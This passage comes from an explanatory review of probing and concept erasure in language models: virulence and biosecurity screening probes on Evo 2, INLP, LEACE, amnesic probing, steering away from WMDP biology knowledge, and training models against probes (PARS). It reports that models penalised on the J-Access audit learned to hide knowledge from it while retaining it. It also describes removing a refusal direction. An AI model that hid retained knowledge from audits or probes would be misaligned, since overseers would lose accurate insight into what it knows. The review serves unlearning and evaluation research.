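They call the correlations for mutation effects modest and say the model's abilities are "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes". Even the 0.46 correlation for virulence corresponds to only about 21% of the variation between strains ($0.46^2 \approx 0.21$). Their evidence comes from only one filtered model, and the virulence data cover only one kind of virus.

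### Why readability fell after layer 28

The virulence probes did well at several layers but much worse after layer 28, where the norms of the hidden states grew drastically. Wei and colleagues suggest that this growth caused the drop. They attribute the growth to Evo 2's architecture, which uses mostly convolutions instead of attention. Each block multiplies several signals computed from the same input, so if two of them double, their product quadruples. The model then adds the result to the residual stream without normalising the sum. It still produces sensible sequences because a final normalising step rescales the hidden state before the output.

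Longer hidden states should not by themselves harm a least-squares probe. If every hidden state became 100 times as long, weights 100 times smaller would give the same predictions. But if a few directions grew much more than the others, they would dominate the dot products $h_i \cdot h$ and obscure the similarities that matter. Rounding errors could have a similar effect. Wei and colleagues don't describe standardising the hidden states, so the information may still be linearly readable in the last layers.

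### Screening DNA with the same model

The same hidden states can help detect dangerous sequences. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) trained probes to flag bacterial genes that confer antibiotic resistance or help bacteria cause disease. They envisage using the probes for a first check that takes little compute, on DNA from mixed samples such as those from sewage or the gut. They read layer 26 because earlier work had found interpretable features there. This layer is just below those where the virulence probes failed.

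For this purpose, the probe needs to recognise new cases, whether the knowledge comes from the model or the labels. It must not be responding to something else, such as the species or the length of the gene. Guntoro and colleagues therefore paired each resistance gene with another gene from the same genome, and each virulence gene with another gene from the same species. The two genes in a pair nearly always had similar lengths and chemical composition. The training and test sets shared no genomes in the resistance data and no species in the virulence data.

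| Task | Probe | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic resistance | Linear, averaged over the region | 0.888 |
| Antibiotic resistance | Attention-weighted | 0.977 |
| Antibiotic resistance, simulated short fragments | Linear | 0.898 |
| Bacterial virulence | Linear | 0.833 |
| Resistance-related prompts behind AI-generated DNA | Linear | 0.599 |

The attention-weighted probe learns which positions to emphasise, and this helps when the gene occupies only part of the region. The weighting may not explain all of the improvement, though, because this probe also trained on a label for the whole region, while the linear probe trained on labels for individual positions.

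Separate probes for five classes of antibiotic show that the signal is fairly specific. Each distinguished its own class from the other four with an AUC of at least 0.989. Most also rejected unrelated genes well, but the beta-lactam probe had an AUC of only 0.783 against a set of just 31 virulence genes.

An earlier Evo model generated the sequences in the last row of the table. Their labels record whether the prompt involved resistance, not whether the generated DNA confers it, so the low score doesn't show that the probe would miss working resistance genes.

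These probes provide no evidence about Evo 2's filter, because their targets are bacterial and the filter excluded viruses. They are also not yet ready for practical use. The short fragments came from a simulator, which makes them easier to handle than real samples, and the main results don't compare the probes with the standard method of matching DNA against databases of known resistance genes. Guntoro and colleagues have withheld their code and data as a biosecurity precaution but will consider requests for access.

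## Using probes to edit or train the model

A linear probe identifies a direction in the hidden states that researchers can use to change the model as well as to measure it. They can remove the direction while the model runs, or train the model until probes fail. Both methods lower the probe's score by design, so a low score afterwards is weaker evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

### Projecting out a direction

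Let $\hat{w}$ be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Projecting it out means subtracting the part of each hidden state that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

After the edit, $\hat{w} \cdot h' = 0$ for every hidden state, so the old probe gives them all the same score. A new probe may still succeed by using another direction.

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates. Those for people born in Lisbon are centered at (1, 1), and those for an equal number born in Oslo are centered at (−1, −1), with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. The best probe relies mainly on the less noisy coordinate, with weights proportional to (4, 1), and classifies 87% of people correctly. Projecting out this direction leaves only the perpendicular direction, (1, −4). The two averages still differ along it, so a new probe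 classifies about 65% correctly.

Projecting out the direction between the two averages, (1, 1), works better. Both cities then have the same average, and in this example no probe can beat guessing. In 2022, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* tested this idea on the gender associations of word vectors. One such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of removing probe directions, and changed the similarities between other words less.

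Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced the repeated version, iterative nullspace projection (*INLP*), in *Null It Out*. They train a probe, project out the directions it uses, train a new probe on the result, and continue until no new probe beats guessing. A probe for twelve cities has twelve weight vectors, so each round can remove up to twelve of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions.

After 35 rounds of edits to word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, so the vectors retained information that linear probes alone would have missed.

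### LEACE

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) gives the same protection against linear probes in one step. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. This holds for every convex loss, including cross-entropy.

One half of the proof shows that, for a convex loss, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess if all the classes have the same average hidden state. A linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's average hidden state. When the classes share one average, this lower bound is the loss of a predictor that gives the same answer for every input, which can't be lower than the loss of the best constant guess.

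Many edits make the class averages equal. LEACE is the one that moves the hidden states least, in mean squared distance, among all edits that apply a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector:

$$h' = h - K^{+} P K\,(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state. The matrix $K$ whitens the data, removing correlations between coordinates and giving every direction the same variance. $P$ projects onto the directions in which the whitened class averages differ, and $K^{+}$ reverses the whitening.

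In the two-city example, projecting out the line between the averages subtracts $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ from both coordinates, while LEACE subtracts $0.8x_1 + 0.2x_2$. If Velda Orrin's hidden state is (1, 4), the projection moves it to (−1.5, 1.5) and LEACE moves it to (−0.6, 2.4). Both edits send the two city averages to (0, 0), but the projection moves the hidden states by a mean squared distance of 4.5, compared with 3.6 for LEACE.

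LEACE also removes fewer dimensions than INLP. It removed 17 dimensions to hide 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than chance.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem concerns average loss, not accuracy. Suppose hidden states have a single coordinate, four people from Lisbon have the values 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four from Oslo all have 0. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, and a probe trained with cross-entropy learns a weight of zero. Yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight people correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that AUROC can exceed 0.5 even when the averages are equal.

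The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole, not to every subset. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a probe can be able to read gender from the nurses' biographies alone even when it can't across the full set of biographies. Similarly, a probe might still read Orrin's birth city if it used only prompts with one wording. Neither INLP nor LEACE protects against nonlinear probes, since distributions with equal averages can still differ greatly.

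Later layers may restore what an edit removes. If LEACE erases the city at "of" in layer 9, attention in layer 10 can copy it from "Orrin" again. The LEACE paper therefore introduces *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer in order, fitting each edit to hidden states changed by the earlier edits. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its loss on ordinary text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the model seems to rely heavily on this information.

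None of these edits changes the model's stored knowledge, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit. Developers can build a projection into the weights by replacing each matrix $M$ that writes to the residual stream with $M - \hat{w}\hat{w}^\top M$, which stops the model from writing along $\hat{w}$. But the weights that recognise Orrin's name may remain, and fine-tuning could connect them to Lisbon along another direction.

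### Amnesic probing

Erasure can also test whether a model uses the information a probe detects. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT's last hidden states and measured how well the model still predicted words. Any large edit can harm a model, so they compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

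They also gave the erased label back to the model and retrained the output layer. If this restores accuracy, the loss of that property can explain the drop. The table shows their results when the word to be predicted was visible in the input. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property removed | Dimensions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy before | Word prediction after | After random removal |
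|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT may have used it only in earlier layers, which this experiment did not edit. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered the score by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions, so the last step seems to depend on them. Little can be concluded about grammatical relations, because INLP removed almost the whole hidden state and random removal did nearly as much damage.

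Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how important the property was to the model. They tested only six properties, so they could easily have missed a real correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries alone shows that probes can accurately detect information the model no longer depends on.

The LEACE paper repeated the part-of-speech test on one BERT layer at a time. Erasure with LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, although earlier work had found that probes identified parts of speech most accurately at lower layers. With INLP, the largest effect had been at layer 6, perhaps because removing hundreds of dimensions is itself damaging.

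### A memorised text without its signature

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, looked for a direction that marks text a model has memorised. They used Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model that can recite software licences from their opening words. They paired seven memorised texts with paraphrases the model had not memorised, trained a probe on six pairs and tested it on the seventh.

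A probe might succeed just because the two sets of texts are worded differently. To account for this, the memorisation-specific gap is defined as the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of a probe that distinguishes two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. The gap reached 0.643 at layer 4.

Projecting out the probe's direction there reduced the gap to 0.161, but the model still recited the texts. The average log-probability per token fell by 0.05 to 0.12 nats, so a typical token became only 5% to 11% less likely. Later layers also rebuilt part of the signature.

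This is largely because the probe's label records only whether a text is memorised, so the direction need not contain any of the words. The experiment shows that removing a readable marker can leave the knowledge intact, but not that removing an answer direction would do the same. The marker itself is also uncertain, because a version of the model with random weights had an average gap of 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model. More than half of the average effect could therefore come from the architecture.

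### Steering away from a hazardous subject

In the master's thesis *Deleting Biological Weapons Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Castaing (2025) trained a probe on Gemma-2-2B to separate the WMDP biology questions from harmless prompts written by another model. Castaing then tried projecting out the probe's direction $v$ and, separately, steering the model by adding a multiple of $v$ to the hidden states.

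Projection had little effect on the model's answers, but steering at a high enough strength reduced WMDP accuracy to nearly chance. Castaing also projected out a difference-of-means direction, but did so to stop the model from refusing questions, so that refusals would not be mistaken for lost knowledge.

The low WMDP score is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. Steered answers drifted into marketing language and became incoherent at higher steering strengths, and Castaing attributes the low score partly to this damage. Answers to harmless prompts degraded almost as quickly as answers to hazardous ones. Castaing did not measure general ability on a benchmark or test whether the knowledge was deleted or only suppressed. The training data for the direction also came from the WMDP questions, so they were a poor test of it.

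Steering could not have deleted the knowledge, because adding a constant vector to the activations removes no information and leaves the weights unchanged. We would expect projection to fail with a topic probe, as it did, because removing the sign that a question is about virology may not remove the answer.

The thesis also shows that probe accuracy can be a poor predictor of where an intervention works. In a quick test with 38 prompts, the probe scored 87% at layer 16 and 100% at layer 25, but steering at layer 16 removed more of the model's ability to answer than steering at layer 25.

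### Training a model to defeat its probes

Developers can change the weights until probes fail, instead of editing hidden states as the model runs. Reisizadeh and colleagues do this with probe-adversarial representation suppression (*PARS*). Its probes are generative, like the ones they used to test other unlearned models.

Training has an inner and an outer problem. The inner problem is to find the best probe $\phi_\ell$ at each of $n$ chosen layers while the model's weights $\theta$ stay fixed. The outer problem is to change $\theta$ so that even those probes do badly:

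$$\min_\theta \left[ L_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{\ell} \min_{\phi_\ell} L_{\mathrm{probe},\ell}(\theta, \phi_\ell) \right]$$

The forget loss is the one used in NPO, and the retain loss is ordinary next-token loss. The probes' loss has a minus sign, so the total loss falls as the probes' loss rises. If a probe at layer 28 can produce "2005", the gradient update changes the layers below it to make that answer harder for the probe to recover.

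Retraining the probes is essential. Otherwise, the model can keep raising an outdated probe's loss by moving the information to directions that the probe misreads, while retaining all of it. With the best probe, the last term has a limit, because a probe can always ignore the hidden state and give every token the same probability. For Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this gives a loss of about 10.4 nats.

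Reisizadeh and colleagues used four layers in the second half of each network. For MUSE-News, the table shows the overlap with the forgotten material. For TOFU, it shows the share of answers that another model judged to contain the right answer. The second number in each pair was measured after 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set. *SAM* is a version of NPO designed to resist such relearning.

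| Method | TOFU questions | MUSE-News, verbatim text | MUSE-News, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| NPO | 18.6, then 20.4 | 0.3, then 41.5 | 41.3, then 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 15.6, then 22.4 | 13.9, then 78.9 | 47.1, then 52.7 |
| SAM | | 0.0, then 41.3 | 42.3, then 50.1 |
| PARS | 13.0, then 20.4 | 0.9, then 26.8 | 40.1, then 45.3 |

On MUSE-News, PARS resisted relearning better than the other methods while scoring about as well as NPO on the retain questions. By these figures, its scores after relearning were 35% lower than SAM's on verbatim text and 10% lower on questions, though the paper's text gives 61% and 19%. On TOFU, PARS produced the most forgetting at first but tied with NPO after relearning.

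PARS did not completely erase the material. Its verbatim score rose from 0.9 to 26.8, almost half the original model's score. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each MUSE-News question, the leakage score was 80.6, compared with 96.4 for the original model. They report no such scores for a model that never saw the articles, so we don't know how much of this reflects surviving knowledge.

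Fine-tuning may also have taught the models some of the text from scratch. SimNPO's verbatim score after relearning was higher than the original model's, which recovery alone would not explain.

The probe evidence for PARS is even weaker, because its training targeted the same kind of probe. The probe that failed to recover the year of the stag party read layer 28, one of the four layers PARS trained on. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not test PARS on WMDP, so its effect on hazardous knowledge is unknown.

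### When the measure becomes the target

A measure that predicts something well can stop doing so once people optimise for it. Ravfogel and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained networks to hide demographic attributes from a classifier. The attributes often seemed hidden, but a new classifier of the same design could still extract them.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tested this problem directly in unlearning. Their audit, *J-Access*, uses a relative of the logit lens that multiplies a hidden state by a matrix approximating the average effect of the later layers, then applies the model's output layer. They ask the model about a forgotten TOFU author without giving the name, and check whether any part of the name appears among the ten highest-scoring tokens. A score of 0 matches a model retrained without the forgotten authors, and 1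 matches the original model.

The audit was useful on models that had not been trained against it. Song and colleagues applied it to 398 public unlearned models, whose median score was 0.69. They then fine-tuned some of these models on part of the forget set. Models with higher scores tended to need fewer steps to recover the other facts (rank correlation −0.70). The audit could not predict which individual facts would return.

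They then added a penalty on J-Access to the unlearning loss and trained three models at each penalty strength. As an independent check, they measured the depth of deletion with a score computed by patching hidden states between models. A higher score means deeper deletion.

| Penalty strength | J-Access | Depth score | Facts recovered by relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
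| 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |

The audit score improved, the depth score barely changed, and relearning recovered more facts. Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to hide knowledge from the audit. General ability also fell, from 0.53 to 0.47, which may have contributed to the increase in recovery. But if the penalty had deleted knowledge, recovery should have fallen.

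J-Access is not a trained linear probe, so the experiment does not show that PARS fails in the same way. PARS's lower scores after relearning on MUSE-News suggest that training against probes can help. They also show that researchers can answer the objection by judging the model with tests that were not used in its training.

Rupa and Andy's work illustrates why one new probe may not be enough. Their method, probe-geometry alignment, trains the model to make memorised texts and their paraphrases score alike on the probe's direction, which it refits every 25 steps. Afterwards, a newly trained probe at the last layer classified every left-out text wrongly. This 0% accuracy doesn't show complete erasure, because reversing the probe's predictions would make them all correct. Rupa and Andy therefore report whichever is higher, the accuracy or one minus the accuracy.

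They interpret the score as a sign that the readout has flipped while the classes remain separable. But equal class averages can also produce such a score, and probably did when Kaleem's probes scored 0% after linear erasure. Testing on memorised texts not used in the training would help distinguish the two explanations.

The method also changed only what a probe could read at the last token. Probes that averaged over all tokens still scored 91% to 96% in layers 3 to 5. When Rupa and Andy trained against those averages too, a new linear probe fell to between 55% and 57% in these layers, but the best nonlinear classifier still reached 70% to 79%. With seven texts, a useless probe averages about 66% under their scoring rule, so it is uncertain whether any nonlinear signal remains.

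### Tests to keep out of training

A developer who trains against probes needs to reserve other tests for judging the result:

- **New probes on the finished model.** Some should use layers, tokens and pooling methods that training did not target.
- **A different kind of readout.** After training against linear probes, this could be a small nonlinear network, the logit lens or a patching test.
- **New prompts.** These should use wordings, and if possible languages, that appear nowhere in the unlearning data.
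- **Relearning.** This needs the usual held-out facts and an absent model for comparison. If the unlearning method itself trains against simulated relearning, the final test should use different data and settings.

Choosing between models also counts as optimisation. A developer who trains 50 versions and releases the one with the lowest probe score has selected for a low score, even if the training loss never included it. Developers should therefore not use the final tests to choose layers, penalties or stopping points, and should run them only after settling on a model.
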